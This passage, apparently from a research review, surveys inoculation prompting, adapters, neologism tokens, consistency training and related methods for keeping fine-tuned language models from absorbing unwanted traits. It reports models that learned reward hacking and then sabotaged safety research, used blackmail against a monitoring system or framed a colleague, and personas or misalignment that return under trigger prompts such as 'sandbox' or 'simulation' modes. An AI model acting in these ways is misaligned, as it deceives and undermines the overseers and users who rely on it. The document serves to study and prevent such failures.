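The losses in other experiments were mostly smaller. GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals less consistently when the prompt requested Spanish. Tan and colleagues can't explain this, since asking for Spanish shouldn't make the model use capitals. Most of the successful prompts in the mathematics task slightly reduced accuracy. Wichers and colleagues also added inoculation prompts to data that didn't contain the bad habit, as would happen with most examples in a real dataset, and found no significant loss on any of the four tasks. But the model trained on polite Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

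Adapters also involve a trade-off between suppressing unwanted traits and preserving wanted ones. Across nine experiments, Riché and colleagues found that the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. Versions that could turn the adapter down during training preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed unwanted traits less. On average, adapters did better overall, but the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much.

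Riché and colleagues also point out that tests of emergent misalignment can make a method look more selective than it is. In the insecure code experiments, the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted behaviour is a broader form of it. Any method that stops a model from generalising will pass these tests, even if it also stops useful habits from spreading. The experiments with Spanish and capitals, or with playfulness and brevity, are stricter tests because both traits would normally spread to new prompts.

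### Telling a model that cheating is acceptable

All the inoculation results so far come from fine-tuning on finished answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model instead produces its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An instruction placed before the task can therefore change both what the model tries and what it learns from the attempt.

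Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models trained this way on coding tasks with exploitable flaws learned to cheat, and then misbehaved more widely, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. When a system prompt told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, they still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to Riché and colleagues. This is the most important practical test of the method, because it used Anthropic's production training and the prompt was the most reliable countermeasure MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

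Permission to cheat can also lead a model to cheat sooner or more often. To address this, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues had the model make its attempts under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, then trained it on those attempts under a prompt that encourages it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes an approach closer to Korbak and colleagues' labels. It labels the kind of evaluation used in training so that a model can learn how its behaviour should change under a stricter one. So far the idea has had only two small trials.

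Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect outside Anthropic. They used the same model and 103 coding problems as in their test of synthetic documents, with a system prompt that described the available ways to cheat. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those that learned under a prompt describing reward hacking as "aligned behavior" scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The idea that reward hacking is aligned therefore helped when it was in the prompt while the model cheated, but not when the model had only absorbed it earlier from synthetic documents.

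In a second outside attempt, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built similar training tasks but found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny adapted two of their misalignment tests from the same work, so differences in how the two groups measured misalignment probably don't fully explain the conflicting results. The models and training tasks also differed, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences determines whether the prompt works.

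## Whether learning stays tied to the framing text

Most tests of inoculation remove the instruction and then count how often the unwanted behaviour appears. A low count could mean that the model learned little of the behaviour, or that it learned it fully but shows it only when a prompt resembles the training prompt. The difference matters once the model is in use, because some users will type something similar, by accident or on purpose.

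Testing an inoculated model with the instruction put back means little without two comparisons. The first is with the original model before fine-tuning, given the same prompt, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" would make many models misbehave without any further training. The second is with a model fine-tuned on the same examples without the instruction, then tested with it. If the inoculated model behaves as badly as this second model, it has learned just as much and only shows it less when the instruction is absent. If it behaves clearly better, the instruction prevented some of the learning.

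What a model learns can also become tied to the training prompt for reasons unrelated to what the prompt requests. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed text placed before every training example can become a condition for the model to show what it learned from those examples. They call this conditionalisation. They reran seven inoculation experiments and concluded that it explains part of the benefit in at least some of them. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt weakened this tie, so the wanted trait spread better to ordinary prompts, but the unwanted trait often spread too. Conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not protect against insecure code.

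### A persona that returns with the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for bad behaviour that is absent in ordinary tests but returns when the prompt resembles the training context. In their clearest case, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions requested the answer in an unusual format. When tested with the same format after ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time.

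The researchers then trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In one copy this failed to suppress the persona, and they left that copy out of the results:

| System prompt in the test | Trained without the inoculation prompt | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Almost never |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |
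| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the copy |

The second row is strong evidence that the persona had become tied to the prompt. The instruction alone doesn't produce the persona, since models trained without the instruction never claimed to be Hitler when given it. The inoculated models had learned the persona at least as well as the others, and they showed it far more reliably under this one prompt.

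The third row, the request to be funny, is harder to interpret. Dubiński and colleagues count it among the triggers that inoculation left behind, but it also more than doubled the rate in models that were never inoculated. A better example is "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt but still brought the persona back at substantial rates. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the training prompt did so too.

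The effect on general misbehaviour was much weaker. On the eight open questions used to test for emergent misalignment, models trained without the prompt gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Inoculated models did so 6% of the time without the prompt and 13% with it. The rate for models trained without the prompt ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the system prompt, so 13% is not clearly worse than 11%.

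A second inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person might have". It left a narrow set of triggers, whereas the first prompt had left many unpredictable ones. Without a system prompt, none of these models claimed to be Hitler. With the full prompt, they did so 90% of the time, but not when the researchers deleted only "well-known" or only "20th-century". Some paraphrases that kept the whole meaning also triggered the claim. The researchers treat the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

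### Harmless prompts that act as triggers

Dubiński and colleagues also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The copies gave misaligned answers both under that prompt and under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A prompt about speaking bluntly and not fearing to offend had an especially large effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under these harmless prompts, so the inoculated training must be the cause.

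Training on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes had a similar effect. When the researchers presented the open questions as material for a class, models trained on those requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. This happened even though the test wording described the answer as free of intentional errors, the opposite of the wording in the training requests. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, so the effect depends on the model.

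A model's behaviour can become conditional on context even when no framing text is added to the training data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Mixing insecure code with ordinary assistant conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the open questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to fill in its answer as Python text.

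The fish and the Python format are part of the training examples themselves, and the model seems to use them as it would a label. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Inoculation, mixing in good data and later training on good data all reduce the general change, but can leave much of what the model learned for particular contexts in place.

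### Evidence that some of the behaviour was never learned

The persona experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers it would not have given itself, even under the inoculation prompt, so it still had much to learn. To test whether a closer match between prompt and answers helps, Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful answers to everything else. They generated the wrong answers either with the model they were about to train or with a different one. After training, they restored the prompt and asked the open questions, which are not trivia:

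| Model | Trained on its own wrong answers | Trained on another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6% misaligned | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1% | 16.1% |

Training a model on its own answers helped DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. A further experiment compared models trained with and without the inoculation prompt when the test included the prompt for both, a comparison that the other experiments mostly lack. The researchers sorted wrong answers from five models by how likely DeepSeek was to produce them. The inoculated DeepSeek models gave misaligned answers between 0.2% and 8.7% of the time, with the lowest rate after training on the most likely answers, compared with 17.9% to 24.9% for those trained without the prompt. Inoculation had therefore prevented part of the learning in DeepSeek as well as hiding part of it. For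 Qwen, the two groups' rates converged when the models were trained on the less likely answers.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a compatible result from three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained when the test included the prompt.

Including written reasoning in the training examples may also help. After training on wrong answers from Qwen, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time with the prompt restored if the examples included Qwen's reasoning, and 6.3% if the researchers had removed it. Both figures are well below the 18.4% from the earlier experiment, in which Qwen wrote its answers without reasoning first, so most of the improvement didn't require keeping the reasoning in the examples.

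These results are relevant to Anthropic's success with inoculation in its production training, where models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Both conditions seem to weaken the tie between what a model learns and the prompt. But Anthropic's researchers measured the drop in misalignment without the inoculation prompt, so the drop doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues approximated Anthropic's training conditions with fine-tuning and didn't run reinforcement learning.

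### Giving clean examples other prompts

If every training example has the same instruction above it, the model never sees how it should behave without one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this with *stratified inoculation*, which requires a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, these were 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. They put varied system prompts above the clean examples, including neutral prompts, irrelevant statements and instructions not to show the unwanted trait, and put the usual inoculation prompt above all the other examples.

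Tests compared stratified inoculation with ordinary inoculation on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one pair, the model was supposed to learn French but not capital letters. In another, it was supposed to learn technical vocabulary from harmful financial advice without learning to give harmful advice. Stratified inoculation caused less *leakage*, meaning the unwanted trait appearing under prompts that don't request it, for all six pairs, including under types of prompt that never appeared in training. On average, it also kept more of the wanted trait.

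To test whether the repeated clean examples alone produced this improvement, the researchers repeated the same examples equally often but put the inoculation prompt above all of them. This did better than ordinary inoculation but not as well as the stratified version, so the varied prompts contributed too. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. When they were neither in French nor in capitals, the model learned almost no French.

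When it is unclear whether an example is clean, it is safer to treat it as contaminated. Flawed examples that slipped into the clean set substantially increased leakage, while clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. Even a clean set of 1% was useful when its examples were repeated.

Averaged over all the prompts that didn't request the trait, leakage was still higher than after training on clean examples alone. The model also still showed the trait when a prompt asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which weakened the trait roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tried adding a password to the inoculation prompt, so that the trait would appear only when both were present. The model showed much less of the trait when the password was wrong or missing than when it was correct.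 An operator could remove the correct password from users' messages.

### A new token taught in midtraining

An English inoculation prompt uses words that will also appear in ordinary conversations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) replaced such a prompt with a *neologism*, here a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The token had no meaning at first, so they had to teach the model what it stood for before using it.

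The researchers started with Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter base model, and midtrained it on about 300 million tokens of generated documents. These describe a "quarantine" mode, named by the new token, in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A typical document shows an assistant playing down the symptoms of a heart attack, then states that the assistant would recommend emergency care outside this mode. After teaching the model to hold a conversation, the researchers fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

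Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. On six broader tests, its average misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. The model also kept harmless styles from the same data, such as answering in German. However, ordinary inoculation prompts reduced risky advice more and did about as well on the broader tests.

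The token was also supposed to make the boundary hard to cross by accident. To test this, the researchers told the model in plain English that it was in some special mode:

| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The model had therefore tied what it learned to a general idea of being in a special environment, and English words can also evoke that idea. This would be a practical problem because developers often test models in sandboxes and simulations.

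The method also depended heavily on training details. It was mostly ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. Adding more documents did not reliably help. In a separate set of runs, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and had risen again by 1.8 billion. Documents about a mode in which the model brings every topic back to baking also reduced misalignment, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning that a special mode exists, regardless of how the model behaves in it.

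### Labels that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught the model its new word differently, by freezing all its existing weights and training only the two lists of numbers that represent the word, about 20 kilobytes in total. They built the training material from about a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but only one showed the unwanted trait. The model had to learn, for example, to call the trait by the new word and to show the trait when asked for that kind of answer.

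They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of flawed examples, with the new word as the entire system prompt, and clean examples under other prompts, as in stratified inoculation. Before release they removed the word from the vocabulary, so the program that splits text into tokens can no longer produce it from ordinary text.

In one test, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters learned from reckless advice about extreme sports. After stratified inoculation with an English prompt, typing that prompt made 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. After inoculation with the new word, typing the English prompt made 0.1% misaligned. Leakage without any such prompt was about the same for both methods. For sports and financial advice, none of 21 typed prompts made the new method's models noticeably more dangerous than the original models. For medical advice and unpopular artistic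 tastes, some prompts did.

These results seem to contradict the leaky boundary that O'Brien and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the O'Brien token acquired its meaning from English documents full of words like "quarantine", while training was changing the whole model. Africa and Holmes show that how a token gets its meaning matters. As a control, they used a new token that was a copy of the word "thing" and did not train its meaning. Typed text that resembled the token could then bring the trait back.

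The method failed on two of the eight tasks. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers to math problems 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the new word, and 17.7% with stratified inoculation in English. The new word also did worse than the English version at keeping harassment out of replies to prompts that asked for it. In OLMo, one of the three models tested, it weakened the wanted trait as well.

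Africa and Holmes conclude that the model still contains the behaviour, but that users can't reach the input that triggers it. Someone with access to the weights could partly recover the behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes also tested a method that directs the updates from flagged examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. Less of the behaviour leaked with this method, but two of the three models kept less of the wanted trait.

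Inoculation adapters replace the label with a frozen set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait during training. Riché and colleagues tested their models with prompts that contradicted an inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The basic adapter left fewer and much weaker triggers than inoculation prompts did. The version that best preserved wanted traits left substantially more triggers than the basic one, so reducing the suppression of those traits also removed some of the protection against triggers. When Africa and Holmes tested an adapter on sports advice, it made the English prompt less effective as a trigger in two of three models but erased the wanted trait.

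### Training away the trigger

Developers know which inoculation prompt was used in training, so they can also keep the prompt and weaken its effect afterwards. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a request the same way with or without certain extra text around it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models that had learned harmful advice under an inoculation prompt.

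Researchers collected 200 answers that each inoculated model gave without the inoculation prompt. Then they put the prompt back above the same questions and trained the model to give its earlier answers. In one version, they first discarded the misaligned answers, which left about 126 examples.

Models trained on sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Consistency training reduced this to almost zero, and the models still behaved well without the prompt. Further training on 200 ordinary instructions helped only partly, so more training alone does not fully explain the improvement.

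Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a reckless adviser. After consistency training on the sports models, misalignment was at most 3% under the paraphrases and indirect prompts. For medical and financial advice, it was at most 4% and 2%, respectively, under every prompt except a generic instruction to be malicious and evil.

One control suggests that a prompt doesn't need to describe bad behaviour to become a trigger. Models trained under a prompt that named only the topic, such as sports advice, showed a similar gap between their behaviour with and without the prompt. This result is evidence against Gautam and colleagues' interpretation of the control, that the description of the trait matters, and fits conditionalisation better.

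Consistency training starts from the model's behaviour without the prompt, so it can only spread good behaviour that inoculation has already produced in that setting. The developer also has to know what to put in the prompt, which is harder when the condition is an accidental feature of the data, like the fish recipes.

### A control input outside the text

All these methods leave the model to infer from text which behaviour fits the situation. Castillo and colleagues instead give it a description of the situation through a separate input. In the weighted sum used earlier for the Norwegian geese, the model estimates the source f from the context, so anyone who writes part of the context can shift that estimate. If f arrives separately, the model only has to calculate

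p(x | context, f)

and the estimate of f drops out.

Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. Before training, the researchers used another model's internal activity to detect features of each short stretch of text, such as its subject or style. They grouped these into 844 features with English descriptions. During pretraining, one part of the network processes a list of features that the upcoming stretch has or lacks. The part that generates text can use the result but can't change it. The researchers also spliced documents together to make the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, so that the model would rely more on the list.

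A user can steer the finished model by describing in one sentence what its answer should contain, and a small additional program converts that description into features. This steering affected Mancelle-3B's answers about as strongly as instructions in the prompt affected those of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, although Mancelle-3B had trained on less than 5% as much text. Its answers were of lower quality. A comparison of two models with about 400 million parameters isolates the effect of the design better, because both trained on the same data with the same recipe. Steering had a far stronger effect on the model with the separate input than on the ordinary one.

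Mancelle-3B's steering also held up better when other text in the prompt pushed against it. After fine-tuning on the same steered conversations with the instructions in its prompt, an older model, Pythia, steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B but lost more of that steering when other text opposed it. Mancelle-3B's greater resistance mostly disappears against someone who can change the model's internal activity directly.

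The main drawback is the computation needed to label the training text. Labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the model was trained on the same documents nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining if the model were trained on each document only once. Mancelle-3B also scored slightly lower than the comparable Pythia model on most general tests, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the repeated data.

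The control input is also not fully separate from the text. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from what it has just read or written, and even during steering the researchers blend these predictions with the chosen features. They acknowledge that carefully written text might therefore influence the control input, though they expect that doing this would require access to the model's weights.

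Their experiments measure how well a user can direct what the model writes, which is an effect on reading. They did not train the model on bad behaviour under one setting of the control input and then test it under another, so it is unknown whether a separate input would confine such behaviour better than a prompt does.

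## Why framing text changes the update: competing explanations

An inoculation prompt can keep a model from learning a behaviour, or it can let the model learn the behaviour but tie it to the prompt. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same model. Warnings placed above false documents often have neither effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how a frame changes a model's weight updates. More than one can be right, because a frame may affect both how much a model learns and which prompts later bring out what it learned.

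### Explaining away

Training changes a model most when the model assigns the text a low probability, so a prompt that makes the text more likely leaves less to learn. For example, if an inoculation prompt asks for rudeness, a rude reply is already likely, so training on it does little to make the model ruder in general. Contextual shadowing is the same effect when the developer wanted the model to learn from the text.

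Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measure how much a prompt explains by comparing two log probabilities:

A(x, y) = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

Here x is the user's request, y is the training answer, s is the inoculation prompt, and p is the probability that the model gives the answer before training. They treat training as if it rewarded each answer according to how much more common it is in the training data than in the model's own output. If q(y | x) is how often the training data answers x with y, then, leaving out a term that is the same for every answer,

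reward without the prompt = β × log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

reward with the prompt = reward without the prompt − β × A(x, y)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose half the training replies to a request are insults, and the untrained model insults the user with a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.25 with it. With β at 1, the reward for insults is log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91 without the prompt. The prompt's score is log(0.25/0.01) = 3.22, which leaves only 0.69. A prompt that raised the probability to 0.5 would leave nothing. One that raised it to 0.9 would leave −0.59, and training would then make the model less insulting.

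This score can detect effects that don't show in a model's behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found coding prompts that never made a base model cheat before training but still protected it. Such a prompt might have raised the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is half the distance to certainty on a logarithmic scale. This is only a possible explanation, because they did not measure it.

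Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting 5% of a model's training examples to add traits such as overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits the model learned. But the prompts gave no consistent improvement when they tried to stop a public dataset from weakening models' refusals of harmful requests, and they left the method out of that experiment. Correcting the reward directly worked better. Their theory treats the two methods as equivalent, so it doesn't explain the difference. They trace several other failures to traits that occur together, which violates their assumption that each trait contributes to the reward separately.

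Wichers and colleagues put the same idea in terms of behaviour, and their full model makes the assumptions behind their simple equation explicit. T(M, C) is how strongly a model M shows a trait T in a context C. M₀ is the model before training and M₁ is the model after training with an instruction s. C₀ is an ordinary context, and Cₛ is the same context with the instruction added. O stands for the training signal, here the training answers, and T*(O) is the level of the trait that fits those answers best. The researchers assume that training succeeds in its own context, so T(M₁, Cₛ) = T*(O). They define k as the change without the instruction divided by the change with it:

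k = [T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(M₁, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

Together these give

T(M₁, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k × [T*(O) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

Suppose the training answers score 90 for rudeness and 80 for persuasiveness. The untrained model scores 10 and 40, and an instruction to be rude raises these scores to 90 and 50. If k is 0.8, the trained model's rudeness without the instruction is 10 + 0.8 × (90 − 90) = 10, so the instruction has completely prevented it from learning to be rude. Its persuasiveness is 40 + 0.8 × (80 − 50) = 64. To reach 80, the instruction would have had to lower the untrained model's persuasiveness to 30. When k is below 1, the trained model therefore shows less of the wanted trait than the training answers do, even if the instruction has no effect on that trait.

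The value of k also distinguishes two effects of an inoculation prompt. If k is 1, everything the model learns under the prompt also appears without it, so the prompt protects only by leaving the model less to learn. If k is 0, the model has learned only how to behave under the prompt. Wichers and colleagues measured values close to 1, but k was close to 0 for the Hitler persona, which appeared reliably under the training prompt and almost never without a prompt.

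If a prompt works by explaining the training answers, it should lower the loss on them before any training. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a set of deliberately evil answers. They compared inoculation prompts with *preventative steering*, which adds a pattern associated with the trait to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. Another model scored the trained models' answers for evil from 0 to 100:

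| Added during training | Loss per token before training | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 92 |
| Evil inoculation prompts | 3.36 | 32 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | About 87 |
| Steering towards evil | 3.97 | 33 |

The prompt results fit the prediction. The evil prompts lowered the loss and protected the model, and the neutral prompts did neither. But steering protected the model about as well while raising the loss, so a frame or other intervention can protect the model without making the training text easier to predict.

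Explaining away also fits a result from Grant and colleagues, who took a model that was already very evil and trained it further on evil answers. The inoculation prompts lowered its final score by only 0.7 points compared with training without them, while steering lowered it by 61. In Wichers and colleagues' equation, a model that already matches the training answers learns nothing more from them, so adding a prompt can't reduce what it learns.

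The number of different prompts mattered, which the theory doesn't predict. The results in the table come from drawing one of three evil prompts at random for each example. A single fixed prompt protected the model almost completely, but also kept it from learning to write in capitals when the evil answers were in capitals. If only the probability of the answers mattered, switching between equally strong prompts should make little difference. This result fits conditionalisation better, since a model can more easily treat a fixed text as a condition for everything in the training examples.

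Explaining away doesn't account for the effect of the random tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to mark definitions as reliable or unreliable. Training losses were almost identical for the two tags, so neither left the model with less to learn. The difference in which definitions the model later used is therefore probably due to the direction of the updates rather than their size.

### Gradient alignment

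Updating a model on one text can help it with another text, hurt it or do nothing, depending on the directions of the two gradients. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small update on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η × (g_D · g_Q)

where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Take a model with only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a definition whose gradient is (3, 4). The loss on a question with gradient (4, 3) falls by 0.01 × (12 + 12) = 0.24. The loss on a question with gradient (4, −3) doesn't change, because 12 − 12 = 0, although both questions have gradients of the same length.

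In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training, one tag always marks correct definitions. They suggest that this stage aligns the gradients of those definitions with those of the matching questions. They draw on Smith and colleagues' finding that training in small batches favours weights for which the gradients of different batches agree. Aligning a correct definition with its questions should harm the training loss less than aligning a false one. In the second stage, training on a new definition with the reliable tag would then also improve the model's answers to questions about it.

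To test this, they measured the *cosine similarity* of the gradients, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0.96 and 0 for the two questions above. They averaged it over all n definitions under a tag and the m questions about each:

average alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ cos(gradient of definition i, gradient of its question j)

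They measured gradient alignment during the first stage, using definitions and questions about people held back for the second stage. The gradients were more closely aligned under the reliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on any of these definitions.

This result nearly restates the effect it is supposed to explain. If learning a definition helps a model answer a question, the gradients for the definition and the question must be aligned to some extent, whatever the cause. But the measurement does show that the first stage had already changed how the model would learn before it saw any new definitions.

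Varying the batch size tests the proposed cause. In Smith and colleagues' theory, the preference for agreeing gradients weakens in proportion to batch size. The tags do have a weaker effect in large batches, which fits the theory, but accuracy also falls overall, so the result is inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think gradient alignment is part of the mechanism, but say it is unclear what produces it and whether small batches are responsible.

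### Selective retrieval

The tags may instead matter when the model answers questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model stores definitions in slightly different places in its weights depending on their tag. During the first stage, it learns to draw on the places that hold reliable definitions, because those help it answer. New definitions are then stored near older ones with the same tag, so the model retrieves those with the reliable tag more often. This explanation is compatible with gradient alignment. Gradient alignment would explain why training produces the difference, and retrieval would explain how the weights implement it.

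In one version of this hypothesis, a question about the alias "xyz" causes the model to retrieve the tag that introduced xyz, and the tag determines whether the model uses the definition. If so, the model's internal activity while it processes the question should contain information about the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this information with *linear probes*, which predict one of two options from a weighted sum of the activity. They trained the probes on questions about some aliases and tested them on questions about others.

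With the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not identify the tag or even tell whether the training data had included a definition of the alias. In the first stage, the tag always indicated whether the definition was correct, so the failure to identify it also suggests that the model doesn't check whether the alias had a correct definition while processing the question.

The probes succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. The reversal curse is a likely reason, since this order trains the model to predict the tag after seeing the alias and the usual order doesn't. But the tags affected what the model could use with both orders, so the effect doesn't seem to require the model to recall the tag. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can hold information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

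The test doesn't rule out a simpler version, in which the model always retrieves from the place where reliable definitions are stored and gets only noise when an alias has no definition there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this plausible, but they can't explain why the probes would fail to distinguish a useful definition from noise.

### Absorption by a role

Training with an inoculation prompt might change a villainous or pretending character that the model can play and leave its usual character unchanged. The model would then learn the behaviour but show it only when playing that role. Tan and colleagues point to a possible parallel in *gradient routing*, a method that sends the updates from chosen examples to particular parts of a network. This method can concentrate a trait in those parts, and the researchers suggest that something related may happen when a prompt ties a trait to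 a context.

Riché and colleagues found that a role can bring out behaviour that a plain request does not. Their ordinary inoculation prompts often failed to draw out harmful advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the model refused. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." But a prompt that draws out more of a behaviour also explains more of it, so this result fits the explaining-away account equally well.

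Grant and colleagues measured which way training pushes the model's usual character, though they did not test for a role directly. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates evil answers from good ones, and calculated its cosine similarity with the change indicated by the training signal. The similarity averaged 0.0122 without a prompt, 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with evil prompts, so the evil prompts removed most of the push towards evil.

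They then altered the gradient in shorter training runs to see whether this push mattered. Forcing it to point away from evil cut the final score from 90.0 to 0.5, so its direction can have a large effect. But removing the push barely changed the score, which went from 90.0 to 89.6 without inoculation and from 1.2 to 1.1 with it. The prompts' protection therefore doesn't depend on their effect along this direction. The inoculated model's usual character still changed somewhat. Without the prompts, its activity had moved 2.2 units towards evil, compared with 5.7 for the unprotected model.

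If a prompt only had to mark the behaviour, neutral prompts should protect as well as evil ones, but in this experiment they barely protected at all. Still, some of what the models learned was tied to the training context. Most of the evil answers that remained after inoculation disappeared when the researchers tested the models with a system prompt not used in training. The score also fell for several models trained with prompts unrelated to evil.

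Africa and Holmes tested more directly where the behaviour goes, using new words that users can't type. When they put a removed word back into a finished model and used it as the prompt, the unwanted behaviour returned. They also compared the model's internal state under the word with its state under about 1,040 typed system prompts. In the tests on sports and financial advice, no typed prompt produced a state close to the one under the word, which explains why typed prompts rarely brought the behaviour back in those tests.

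The label didn't need a meaning to keep the behaviour tied to it. When the label was absent, danger scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.152 for Africa and Holmes's untrained copies of "thing", 0.129 for trained words and 0.126 for ordinary English labels. But behaviour tied to untrained words was easier to trigger with other text. In Qwen, even the letter "z" could bring back behaviour tied to a word with random starting values.

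This seems to contradict Grant and colleagues' experiment, in which neutral prompts failed. The results probably differ because half of Africa and Holmes's training examples showed good behaviour under other prompts. A model can learn from this contrast that an arbitrary word marks the bad examples. Without the contrast, the prompt probably has to evoke the behaviour on its own. "Role" may therefore be too narrow a term, since a meaningless label can also absorb the behaviour.

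Another of their controls is hard to reconcile with explaining away. They trained models to associate an English label more strongly with the bad behaviour before inoculating with it. In Qwen, this alone made more than 70% of answers misaligned under the label. Across all the models tested, the average danger score without the label barely changed, from 0.126 to 0.123, although explaining away predicts that a label that already elicits the behaviour so strongly should leave less to learn. The label became a stronger trigger, with misaligned answers rising from 17.9% to 25.7%.

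Absorption is also incomplete. The more fine-tuning shifted a model's ordinary behaviour towards the trait, the more the trait appeared without the label. On the mathematics task, typed prompts could not reach the label, but models still agreed with users' wrong answers.

### Why pretending works better than a warning

Slocum and colleagues found that warnings above false documents had little effect on belief in plausible claims, while an instruction to pretend in chats prevented that belief. Similarly, Penman (2026) reports in *Epistemic Goggles* that models still believe the main claims of documents marked as fictional at both the beginning and the end. As a remedy, Penman proposes a separately trained module that edits the gradient to impose the fictional frame.

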